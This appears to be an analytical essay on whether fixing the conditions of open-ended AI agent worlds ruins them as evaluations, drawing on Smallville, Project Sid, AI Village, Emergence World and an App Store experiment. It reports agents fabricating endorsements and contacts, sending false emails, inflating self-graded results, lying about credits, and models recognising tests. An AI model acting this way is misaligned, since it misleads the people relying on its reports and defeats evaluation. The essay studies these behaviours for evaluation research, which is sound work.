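# Whether standardising open-ended agent worlds destroys their evaluative value

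## What an open-ended agent world is and what can be standardised in it

An open-ended agent world is a persistent environment in which AI agents act for a long time without a fixed task list or a single success score. Some are simulated towns, some run inside video games, and some give agents live access to the internet. Researchers start the world, let the agents live or work together for hours or weeks, and study what happened. A run is one history of such a world, from its starting state to its end.

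*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarking, the usual way of measuring AI agents, as the automatic grading of agents on a large suite of tasks. This produces scores that anyone can compare. A run of an open-ended agent world, by contrast, mostly produces a log, often an enormous one, and two runs may have little in common. So evaluators who want to compare models, or to follow one model family over time, have a reason to make their worlds more uniform. Critics reply that a uniform world is hardly worth running. Who is right depends a good deal on what the evaluator makes uniform, and there are several options.

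### Agents and the worlds around them

A language model by itself turns text into text and keeps no record of earlier calls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and adapts to the feedback. In its account, a language model becomes an agent when combined with a harness, which is ordinary program code around the model. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's description, recent events and the available actions. The model returns text, and the harness carries out the action in it, such as sending a message. The harness then adds the outcome to the next prompt and repeats the cycle without human involvement.

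A world supplies this loop with tools, memory, other agents and a clock. Tools are the actions that the software will carry out, such as walking to a shop or paying a bill. Memory is a store outside the model, from which the harness copies selected entries into each prompt. The other agents are loops of the same kind, running on the same model or a different one, and each agent receives the others' words and actions as observations. The clock moves the world forward step by step, so that plans, deadlines and elections can refer to particular times.

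### Smallville and Project Sid

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) combined these parts in Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents running on the ChatGPT model available at the time. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description, which the software split at the semicolons to form the agent's first memories. At every time step, the town's server sent each agent what was within its visual range. The harness stored this in the agent's memory and prompted the model to decide whether the agent should react or continue with its plan.

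The memories soon outgrew what a prompt could hold, so the harness ranked them by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

It rescaled each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance was the model's own rating of the memory, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning lay to the current situation. Two or three times a game day, once enough important events had piled up, the harness also asked the model for more general conclusions, and stored those as memories too. (Park and colleagues warn that verbs such as "decide", used of these agents, are shorthand and imply no human-like agency. The same goes for their use here.)

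The researchers started the simulation with one agent, Isabella, planning a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, running for mayor. They then let the town run for two game days without intervening and asked all 25 agents the same questions. The number who knew about the party had risen from one to thirteen, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from one to eight. Five of the twelve agents whom Isabella's invitation had reached came to the party. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives Smallville's range as one to seven simulated days, but the published evaluation of the whole town covers two.

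Several agents also learned that the town had a bar and began going there for lunch, although the designers had meant it for evenings. Park and colleagues list this among the errors. It is a small example of unanticipated behaviour, which is behaviour that the evaluators neither planned to elicit nor had a measure for before the run.

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the developer Altera, moved the idea into the building game Minecraft and used more agents, with 500 or more in some runs. In its most open experiments, 50 agents with distinct personalities shared a randomly generated map for over four hours, or twelve in-game days. They could do anything the game allows and talk to anyone, and the researchers looked at who came to like whom.

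The same report also contains much more tightly controlled experiments, which are close to laboratory experiments, with planned events, a fixed schedule and repeated runs for each condition. In one, 25 ordinary agents lived under a tax law for 20 minutes, together with an election manager and three influencers whom the researchers had instructed to argue for or against taxation. Every two minutes, a signal gave agents 20 seconds to pay into a community chest. After ten minutes, the manager amended the law according to a vote. Agents paid about 20% of their possessions when the tax rate was 20%. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and agents then paid 9%. When the researchers froze the law as a control, payments did not change.

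A 500-agent run in *Project Sid* mixed the two approaches. The researchers placed 20 priests of a parody religion in one village and counted the religion's keywords in the other agents' speech. They also tracked topics they had not planted, and found that one town was especially interested in ecology and another in pranks.

It would be hard to say whether that run was open-ended or controlled. Van Duijn and colleagues say open-ended simulations and those with assigned roles differ in degree rather than kind, since even the open ones contain design choices that influence the outcome. But "degree" may be too simple a word, because it suggests that simulations differ along only one dimension.

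### Seven layers that an evaluator can fix

Standardising a world means keeping some part of it the same across runs. At least seven parts, or layers, can be standardised. To distinguish them, suppose that ten agents live in a small town and share a treasury.

The starting state is everything true at the first tick, including the map, the agents' opening memories and who owns what. In the town, the treasury holds 1,000 coins, each agent has 50, one agent is the treasurer, and two others remember an old quarrel about a debt. The evaluator fixes this layer by loading the same saved file each time. The starting state also includes seeds, such as Isabella's plan for a party in Smallville, even though its effects came two days later.

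Rules and tools determine what agents can do and under what conditions. The town's agents can talk, write letters, pay, propose and vote, and any payment from the treasury above 20 coins needs six votes. The software may enforce that rule or merely tell the agents about it, a difference that is easy to overlook. If the software blocks unapproved payments, no agent can embezzle, so a hundred runs without embezzlement are no evidence of whether the model would do so if it could.

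Outside inputs are whatever enters from beyond the world, such as news, weather or web pages. Our town receives a daily grain price. The evaluator can take it from a live market, replay a recorded series, or cut it off, as Akkil and colleagues can with the live news and weather in their world. Live inputs make results harder to compare over time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information an agent can find online keeps growing, so running the same evaluation a year later no longer gives comparable results.

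The population is the number of agents, their characters, and the model behind each. To compare models, an evaluator has to change this layer, and can do so in more than one way. The evaluator can run all ten agents on model A and then all ten on model B, which compares whole towns, since the treasurer's neighbours change too. Or the evaluator can change only the treasurer's model and keep the other nine agents on a third model throughout, which compares the two models in that one role.

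A probe is an event or request that the evaluator plans and inserts to see how agents respond. For example, on day 12 a travelling merchant might write to the treasurer, ask for 200 coins without a vote, and promise to return 250 within the week. The letter is the probe, and the scenario is the prepared situation around it, which consists of the merchant, the treasurer's position of trust, and the tempting profit. An evaluator can fix the letter's wording and the day it arrives, or fix only the type of temptation and let the rest vary.

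Run length is how long the world lasts, and budget is how much computation each agent may use. The town might run for 30 days with 50 model calls per agent per day. Cost often determines both settings. Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model use and took several real days.

The final layer, scoring, is how the evaluator turns a run into a finding. It could be the treasury's balance on day 30, the share of runs in which the treasurer pays the merchant, or a researcher's reading of the whole log. Unlike the other six layers, scoring need not affect the run. *Project Sid* used a language model to sort agents into roles such as farmer and guard, based on records of their goals, after the simulations had finished. Another team could sort the same records differently.

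Even if we crudely treat each of the seven layers as either fixed or free, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to set up the town. Three examples follow.

| Layer | Loose town | Common-start town | Exam town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | new for each run | same saved file | same saved file |
| Rules and tools | same | same | same |
| Outside inputs | live grain price | recorded grain price | recorded grain price |
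| Population | whatever models are to hand | same characters, one model at a time | same characters, only the treasurer's model changes |
| Planned events | none | none | merchant's letter on day 12, four more probes later |
| Run length and budget | until the money runs out | 30 days, 50 calls a day | 30 days, 50 calls a day |
| Scoring | reading the log | reading the log | pass or fail on each probe |

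The common-start town and the exam town can both fairly be called standardised, and they have much in common. But only the exam town has probes, which make it something like a benchmark set in a town.

Fixing layers also does not make every run follow the same history. A language model's output normally involves some random sampling, and van Duijn and colleagues note that a small variation in one agent can change the course of an entire open-ended simulation. Park and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to compare versions of their agent with parts of its memory switched off. Rerunning the town for each version would have led to different states and made comparison difficult, so they ran the full version through the two days and then had every version answer interview questions based on that same history.

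### The argument against standardising

The reasons to standardise agent worlds are the same as for any measurement. Kapoor and colleagues write that without standardisation, different groups get incomparable results, outsiders struggle to reproduce a run, and the variation between runs of one agent can exceed the difference between two agents. They are discussing "open-world evaluations", a wider category that includes single long tasks such as writing a compiler, as well as AI Village, where several agents pursue open-ended group goals. The same trade-off applies to open-ended agent worlds.

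Against this stands an argument about evaluative value, meaning what a run lets an evaluator justifiably conclude: that a behaviour exists, how often it occurs, or how models compare. In numbered form it goes:

1. Models overfit to fixed probes.
2. Models recognise fixed probes as tests.
3. Fixed probes crowd out unanticipated behaviour.
4. Unanticipated behaviour was the main reason to run open-ended agent worlds.

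Therefore, standardising these worlds destroys their evaluative value.

Premise 1 concerns planned events and scoring. A model overfits when it does well on the fixed probes but not on fresh probes of the same kind. Once the merchant's letter is public, or its type is familiar, developers can train on similar letters without cheating, and the treasurer's model may then turn down every merchant and still pay a forged invoice. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that training by trial and reward increasingly resembles the benchmarks.

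Premise 2 starts from planned events but also applies to other parts of the world. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A stranger's offer that is too good might reveal the test, but so might an outside input, such as a grain price that stops on a certain date, or the starting state, such as a town in which only the treasurer has anything interesting to do. The treasurer's refusal would then show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A model can recognise a test even when the letter it receives is one that no developer has trained on, so premise 2 could hold where premise 1 fails.

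The worry in premise 3 is about everything around the probes, and it involves the layers of planned events, run length and budget, and scoring. Five probes in 30 days use up model calls and conversation that the agents would otherwise have spent on their own affairs, perhaps on the old quarrel about the debt. Evaluators who have a pass mark to report may also stop reading the rest of the log. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow metrics together stifle emergence, which would involve the layers of outside inputs and rules as well. It is a position paper based on a review of other work, and it includes no experiment comparing fixed worlds with free ones.

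Premise 4 is about purpose, and no layer corresponds to it neatly. Scoring is the closest, since unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that nobody had prepared a measure for. Chen and colleagues state the underlying view most plainly when they call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". Kapoor and colleagues value open-world runs for a related reason, that they give early warning of what AI systems will soon be able to do. In their first experiment, an agent published an app in Apple's App Store as assigned, but also made up a telephone number for the review process without being asked to.

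The four premises fall into two separate pairs. The first two, if true, spoil the evidence that probes produce, even for an evaluator with no interest in surprises. The last two concern what is lost from the rest of the run, which would matter even if every probe worked perfectly.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises, because premises 1 to 3 are about fixed probes and the conclusion is about standardising in general. The common-start town holds most of its layers fixed and contains no probe, so the argument applies to it only if fixing those other layers does similar harm. Kapoor and colleagues come close to saying that it does. They accept the loss of standardisation because they think standardisation is one of the things that limit how well benchmarks measure the intended abilities, at least for the most capable systems.

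## What an open-ended run can show and what it cannot

Premise 4 of the argument against standardising is that unanticipated behaviour was the main reason to run open-ended agent worlds. Whether this is true depends on what else the runs are good for. They can have four kinds of evaluative value, which need very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the software for the town with the shared treasury counts votes without checking who cast them. On day 19 the treasurer forges a sixth vote and pays a friend 100 coins. An evaluator who finds this in the log might draw any of four conclusions.

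| Kind of value | Conclusion about the treasurer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | This model can forge a vote without prompting | One clear case |
| Early warning | Agents handling real money may soon do the same | One clear case, and a reason to expect more of them outside the town |
| Frequency | The model forges votes in about one run in ten | Many runs under the same conditions |
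| Comparison | It forges votes more often than its predecessor did | Two frequencies, with everything but the model held equal |

If a run with almost nothing fixed can supply only the first two, then premise 4 is at least close to the truth.

### AI Village

The best-documented world of this loose sort is AI Village, which the non-profit project AI Digest has run every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents share a group chat. AI Digest posts a new goal every week or few weeks, such as raising money for charity, and sometimes lets the agents choose their own. Nineteen models from five companies took part between April and December 2025, over 16 goals. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that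 by 2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, the harness encourages an agent to write down what to remember. These notes carry over from one goal to the next, so the Village's 16 goals are parts of a single unfinished run rather than 16 separate ones.

The makers of the AI Village hold very little constant. The agents all have nearly the same tools, and in a typical week they get an opening message and between one and four steering messages. Nearly everything else changes, including the line-up of models, the hours and the internet. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, therefore calls the events of the Village "existence proofs" and warns that another run might have gone entirely differently.

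*My pitch for the AI Village* argues for funding this kind of open-ended run. Its author gave the project $100,000 and admits to some bias, having suggested the idea. The essay calls the Village "kinda an anti-benchmark" because nobody breaks the problem down for the agents, so they have to work out what an open-ended goal involves and which part of it they could manage. The author expects this to reveal "unknown unknowns" and sees the Village as a search for surprising abilities that current agents may already have.

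The same essay also calls the Village a qualitative benchmark, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. It likens the Village to a chart of pictures made by successive versions of the image generator Midjourney from the same prompt. The fixed prompt is what makes the pictures comparable. If each version had been given a different prompt, a viewer could still see what each could draw, but would have trouble judging how much better the later ones were. A search for surprises doesn't need a fixed prompt and would probably do better without one.

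In one open-ended run, agents were organising an event when o3, an OpenAI model, began treating a nonexistent contact list of 93 people as real. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and Tekofsky estimates that the error took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. A test of o3 alone might have revealed the error, but it could not have shown it spreading to other agents.

The other case began with the goal of reducing global poverty. Several Claude agents promoted a web tool for checking whether people were eligible for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, answered their emails, and it declined. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The other agents repeated this, and dozens of emails later Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.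 Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and the supposed validation.

Over two weeks, during this goal and another, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anybody because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

A polite refusal turned into an endorsement as it passed through several agents' memories. This counts as unanticipated because the makers had neither planned for it nor had a way to measure it. Language models were known to make things up, and Tekofsky concedes that people could have foreseen all of these events, but hardly anyone would have written a test for this one.

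### When the agents wrote the benchmark

In the summer of 2025, the Village's makers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and then test themselves on it. The Village therefore had its own standardised test for a few weeks.

AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* recounts the run in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, the agents spent the first ten days writing task descriptions and scoring rubrics, until one of the makers told them to start doing the tasks. Claude Opus 4 then raced ahead, completing 30 benchmarks in four days and 50 within ten. Meanwhile, o3 spent almost two weeks trying to restore one missing row of the master scoresheet, and was still scrolling through the spreadsheet's version history when the season ended.

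Opus 4 was far ahead on the count of completed tests, and the summary credits it with "impressive rapid prototyping abilities". But in one of Tekofsky's two accounts, Opus 4 kept producing descriptions in place of actual work, or interfaces with nothing behind them. In the other, it had done only a fraction of the 50 or more tests it claimed. So the score was wrong, and the summary seems to be based on the agent's own claims. Someone had to look at what Opus 4 had made to learn that it inflates its results when it grades itself.

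This gives premise 4 some support, since the interesting behaviour lay outside the scores. But it is weak evidence against fixed tests in general, because the agents wrote, took and marked the tests themselves, which no sensible evaluator would allow. An outside marker who clicked on a few buttons would have noticed that the buttons did nothing.

### Early warning from the App Store

The Village's best finds came by accident, whereas the App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues was designed to test whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's submission process.

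The experiment is an example of what they call an open-world evaluation, for which they give five criteria:

- The agent works in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- Humans may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the logs, not on an average score.

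No single criterion is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, count a run in which Claude played a Pokémon game, although the environment was closed. The App Store experiment fits the overall pattern but is not an open-ended agent world, because it had a single assigned task and a success criterion that the researchers chose beforehand.

Claude Opus 4.6 ran in a harness called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and the accounts it would need. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

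Humans intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a harness crash. The fifth, the only avoidable one, came when the agent could not find login details the researchers had already given it.

This is a straightforward existence proof, but the researchers also wanted it to be an early warning, which depends on their argument that what agents can do today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. The costs support that argument. A spammer would have to set up the harness only once, which would take about eight hours of work and $50, and could then submit app after app at perhaps $25 each. The researchers told Apple four weeks before publishing.

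Those prices come from the run, but the assumption that agents will keep needing less help does not. The run also doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections.

This example is a problem for Premise 4. The main result answered a question the researchers had asked in advance, and it was still a useful warning. An evaluator can get early warning from a planned task even when nothing surprising happens.

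The run did produce two surprises, though. The agent made up the telephone number, even though it had asked for help with the login details elsewhere in the run. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have encouraged it to minimise visible requests for help, and they find it hard to predict when such an agent will ask and when it will quietly make something up. While waiting for Apple, the agent also cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3, without being asked, by handing status checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app reached the store would have missed both behaviours.

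### What the readers of a log miss

An unanticipated behaviour is useful to evaluators only if they notice it. The researchers in the App Store experiment checked on the agent every day but didn't notice the invented number until a later review of the logs. They list incomplete reading among the method's limits. The transcript of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a single pass through it may miss something that matters.

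The Village gives a rough idea of how much people can miss. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that its makers had not noticed any "smoking gun", meaning an agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie, and then lied. They later went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one summary in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that did not exist. Some of the 64 may date from after November, but probably not all.

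Binksmith admits that the makers never look into a great deal of what happens in the Village. They have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people to study the data. This may well turn up more existence proofs from a run that is already paid for. Until that work is done, "we never saw an agent do that" is weak evidence that no agent in the Village did it, and weaker evidence that no agent would do it in a second Village.

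### How many runs a rare behaviour takes

Suppose the treasurer forges a vote in a fraction p of all runs, and that runs are independent of one another. The chance of seeing at least one forgery in n runs is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 2% chance of occurring in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. An evaluator needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

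| True rate per run | Chance of at least one case in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 598 |

A handful of runs will therefore usually reveal a common behaviour but miss a rare one. That is fine for many purposes, but a model that forges votes in 2% of runs should not be put in charge of many treasuries.

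The same formula limits what an evaluator can conclude from seeing nothing. Suppose n runs go by without a forgery. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record like that would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five clean runs, the bound is 45%. The treasurer could be forging votes in almost half of all runs, and five clean runs in a row would be unlikely but still plausible. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the bound below 5%. After a single clean run, the bound is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

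These figures hold only if the readers catch every forgery. If they catch half, a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs is detected in only 1%, and the number of runs needed rises from 149 to 299. Similarly, 59 runs with no detected forgery would bound the true rate at about 10%, not 5%.

Few people can afford this many runs. At $991 each, 149 App Store runs would cost about $148,000, and Apple might object to so many similar breathing apps. The Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month, so running 59 separate Villages for a year each would cost about $7 million.

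The numbers so far are for a behaviour that the evaluator has named in advance, but people who run loose worlds are usually looking for anything odd. If 100 different odd behaviours each had an independent 2% chance of turning up in a run, the chance that a single run would contain at least one of them would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The figure of 100 is made up, but any long list of such behaviours would support the same point. One loose run is quite a good way to find some rare behaviour, even though it is a bad way to look for a particular one. This is probably the best argument for premise 4.

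Any of the 100 behaviours that appears in the run will look like part of the model's character, but a second run would have only a 2% chance of repeating it.

A very long run only partly makes up for the lack of repeats. The 64 fabrications in 109,000 summaries give a rate per summary, but only for those agents in that history, and the cases are unlikely to be independent, because one event can lead to the next. In an example from Tekofsky, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted repeated interface errors in its memory during a contest to sell merchandise, and so came to expect that its next misclick would be a bug too. She also points out that with only one copy of each model in the Village, nobody can tell a habit of the model from a habit of that copy.

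The Village's makers came closest to a repeat when they added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with a different harness. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies, which is mildly reassuring. But both copies ran in the same Village, among the same agents, so whatever happened to one could affect the other.

The makers also change the world when something goes wrong in it, as they should. After the 300 emails, they told the agents not to send unsolicited ones, and later they added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting people. Strangers now get less spam, but nobody can use the Village to find out how often newer models would have sent those emails under the old rules.

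Other large worlds are in a similar position. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a persistent artificial society open to the public. The paper combines controlled comparisons within a batch of agents with observational findings from the public deployment, and leaves replication across different random starts to future work.

### Comparing models and dates

Comparing two models takes more runs than estimating how often one model does something, because chance can affect both models' results. Suppose two identical models each forge a vote in half of their runs. With one run per model, an evaluator will see a difference between them half the time.

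Running each model five times helps only somewhat. Suppose model A forges a vote in one of its five runs and model B in three. If both models were equally likely to forge votes, at least three of the four forgeries would fall in B's runs by chance about 26% of the time. To distinguish a 2% rate from a 10% rate with 80% power in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator would need roughly 140 runs per model. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations, which people often run once or a few times, are not useful for comparing models' performance.

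More runs would not help if the world changed between them, as the Village's makers found when they repeated their charity goal a year later. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but $510 in 2026, even though the 2026 models were much more capable and ran for a similar number of hours.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives a good explanation for why the agents raised less in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, human viewers could talk to the agents in the group chat, help them and cheer them on, and those viewers were the main source of donations. By 2026, the chat was for agents only, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The 2026 agents had also just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which were unlikely donors. The goal was the same, but the population, the outside inputs and the starting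 state had all changed.

Tekofsky says the older models were obviously not better at fundraising. She is surely right, but she has to rely on other evidence about the models to say so. If the 2026 agents had raised $5,000, the world would still have changed in the same ways, and it would have been very tempting to call the result progress.

The makers say that agents from late 2025 substantially outperformed those from early 2025. Their best evidence comes from agents that worked on the same goal at the same time with mostly the same tools, which avoids the problem with the charity comparison. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8. But there was only one copy of each model, and one had been collecting memories for months longer than the other.

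When the makers wanted to know what caused something, they deliberately changed the world. In a contest to play as many games as possible, the agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. To test whether the sharing raised the scores, the makers ran the goal again without shared information in the group chat, and the agents stuck with whatever game they had landed on first. Holding the goal fixed and removing one channel went some way towards answering the question, which watching the original contest for longer would not have settled.

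### What one run licenses

An evaluator can conclude from one run that a particular model, in a particular harness and with a certain amount of human help, did a particular thing. The human help is easy to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues list the difficulty of separating the agent's contribution from a person's among the limits of their method, and they ask evaluators to record exactly when and why a person stepped in. They also ask evaluators to state which ability they are testing, publish the logs and report the cost. These requests standardise how runs are reported without changing the world in which the agent acts.

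If a behaviour appears in a single run, that is enough to refute a claim that the model never does it or cannot do it. If the evaluator named the behaviour before the run, its appearance is also weak evidence about frequency, since a behaviour with a rate below 5% would have had less than a 5% chance of appearing. There is no such bound for a behaviour that someone first noticed in the log afterwards, because they could have noticed some other oddity instead. Unanticipated behaviours are always found this way, so finding out whether they are typical takes new runs and a measure designed for them.

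Premise 4 is mostly right about what loose worlds do best, but too strong if it means that evaluators wanted only surprises. The App Store researchers had a question in mind, and the Village's makers want to track progress. The premise also supports the argument's conclusion less than it seems to. A loose run provides almost no basis for estimating frequencies or comparing models, so standardising can destroy little of that value and might well create some. Any harm from standardising must be to existence proofs and early warnings.

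## Fixing the starting conditions while leaving events free

If standardising destroys existence proofs and early warnings, the damage should show in a world where the evaluators fix almost everything except what happens next. Emergence World, a platform built by the New York company Emergence AI, comes close to that and resembles the common-start town on a larger scale. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of one simulated city, changed the language model behind the agents, and left events to the agents. The platform can also stage planned shocks, but the study describes none.

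### Five copies of one city

Each of the five cities had more than 40 locations and ten agents. The agents had the same names and jobs in every city, such as Genome the scientist, Anchor the conflict mediator and Flora the resource strategist. Every agent began with three credits, no memories and no opinion of its neighbours. Each also had over 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to walk to the town hall to vote.

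The rules also gave agents a reason to act. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging required credits, which an agent could ask for, steal, or win in a regular contest judged by its peers. Agents could also propose laws. A law passed once seven of the ten agents supported it, and an administrator program then put it into effect, even if the law permanently removed an agent.

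Four cities each ran on a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues mostly chose cheaper models because ten agents use a lot of computation over 15 days, so the results are a poor guide to any company's best model. The prompts also differed, because each agent's prompt names the model it runs on. This probably matters little, but an agent might behave as people expect Grok to behave because its prompt calls it Grok.

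The outside inputs were New York's weather, the news and the internet. All five cities received the weather and news on the same schedule, which fixes inputs but leaves events free. Rain on day 5 falls on every city, whatever the agents have been doing, and the evaluator isn't looking for a particular response. To fix an event, such as the merchant's letter to the treasurer on day 12, the evaluator has to decide in advance what will happen to whom, and usually also how to score the response. The treasurer must also still be there on day 12, and in the Grok city all ten agents were dead within four days.

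### Five different histories

Akkil and colleagues scored the cities on eleven indicators and warn that no single one is enough to describe a city. These are the results for the three cities with survivors, with some indicators reduced to their main figure:

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2. Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 or 237 |
| 3. Share of votes in favour | 98% | 55–85% | near 55% |
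| 4. Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 5. Tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| 6. Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |
| 7. Declared relationships, as a share of the 90 possible | 36% | 48% | 38% |
| 8. Inequality of credits (0 = equal, 1 = one agent has all) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 9. New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |
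| 10. Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| 11. New tools that agents made | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Grok city recorded 183 crimes before it died out. The GPT-5-mini city recorded only two, but its agents neglected their own survival and all died within seven days without casting a vote. Agents in the Claude city cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the crimes in the Gemini city included 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts.

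The cities still produced surprises from a fixed start. In the mixed city, a Gemini agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The survivors spent days preparing to welcome a new agent, Lux, who never arrived. Lovely, one of the two Claude agents there, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls with four predictions dated in advance, and built a five-column brick monument to the dead. A test-writer would probably not have prepared a score for any of this. But Akkil and colleagues didn't run the city from a variety of starts, so we can't tell how many other surprises the fixed start prevented.

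The figures come from one representative run per city. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but each city's overall character stayed the same. They don't say how many runs they did or how widely the numbers ranged. Suppose they did three runs per model, and every Claude run had fewer crimes than every Gemini run. If the models were really alike, this would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs have the fewest crimes. With five runs each, it would be one time in 252. So the largest differences are probably real, even though one published run per model would normally be too few to tell.

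The paper applies its labels for a city's overall character loosely, so it would help to know how they were assigned. It defines "collapse" as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the 15 days are up. Three of the five cities meet that definition, but only Grok's is given the label. The GPT-5-mini city, where every agent died, is put under a heading whose definition requires an intact population.

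### Grok among other models

Crimes made up 4.6% of the agents' actions in the Grok city, but 0.4% of the three Grok agents' actions in the mixed city (10 of 2,277). Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and argue that safety is a property of the whole population of agents as well as of each model.

This may be right, but the two rates cover different jobs. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, including the mediator and the resource strategist, who were heavily involved in the Grok city's first fights. In the mixed city, Gemini had both of those roles, and Grok had only the scientist, the intelligence specialist and an engineer. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both cities, which is possible because the company has released the logs.

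The evidence for influence in the other direction concerns Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude city and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed one. At the mixed city's rate, an agent would commit no violations in 1,826 actions about 26% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence of influence. Kade's three violations were a threat and two thefts, all aimed at Flora, an agent running on Gemini that had burned Kade's home twice. Retaliation would explain them as well as the account in the company's blog post, which describes Claude agents as adopting coercive tactics from their surroundings. Nobody burned anything down in the Claude city, so Kade had no such reason to retaliate there.

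The mixed city's crime total is also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues put it at 352 in the blog post, but the counts by agent in their paper add up to 237. The 237 includes Kade's threat, although the paper doesn't define threats as crimes. The same counts show 28 fires set by Flora and 55 in the whole city, but in the paper's narrative of the run, Flora alone set 56. Akkil and colleagues don't explain the differences in either document.

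The paper and the blog post also differ on why crime in the mixed city levelled off. The paper suggests that the population may have developed some internal restraint. The blog post mentions that seven of the agents died at about that time, which would be enough to explain the levelling off.

### Zero crimes and 18 deceptions

The second indicator defines a crime as the successful use of one of three tools: punching an agent, stealing its credits, or setting fire to a building. The Claude city recorded zero crimes, and this was the result that others repeated. Angelo (2026) reported the zero in Fortune, in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, but did not mention any deception. The blog post's account of the Claude city did not mention any either.

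The tenth indicator covers misconduct through ordinary speech, such as lying or buying votes, which no crime tool records. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions in the five cities. They checked every action it flagged as deceptive against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude city, the most of any city. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed just one credit, when the ledger showed it still had some. The harness puts an agent's balance in its prompt at the start of every turn, so an honest mistake is unlikely.

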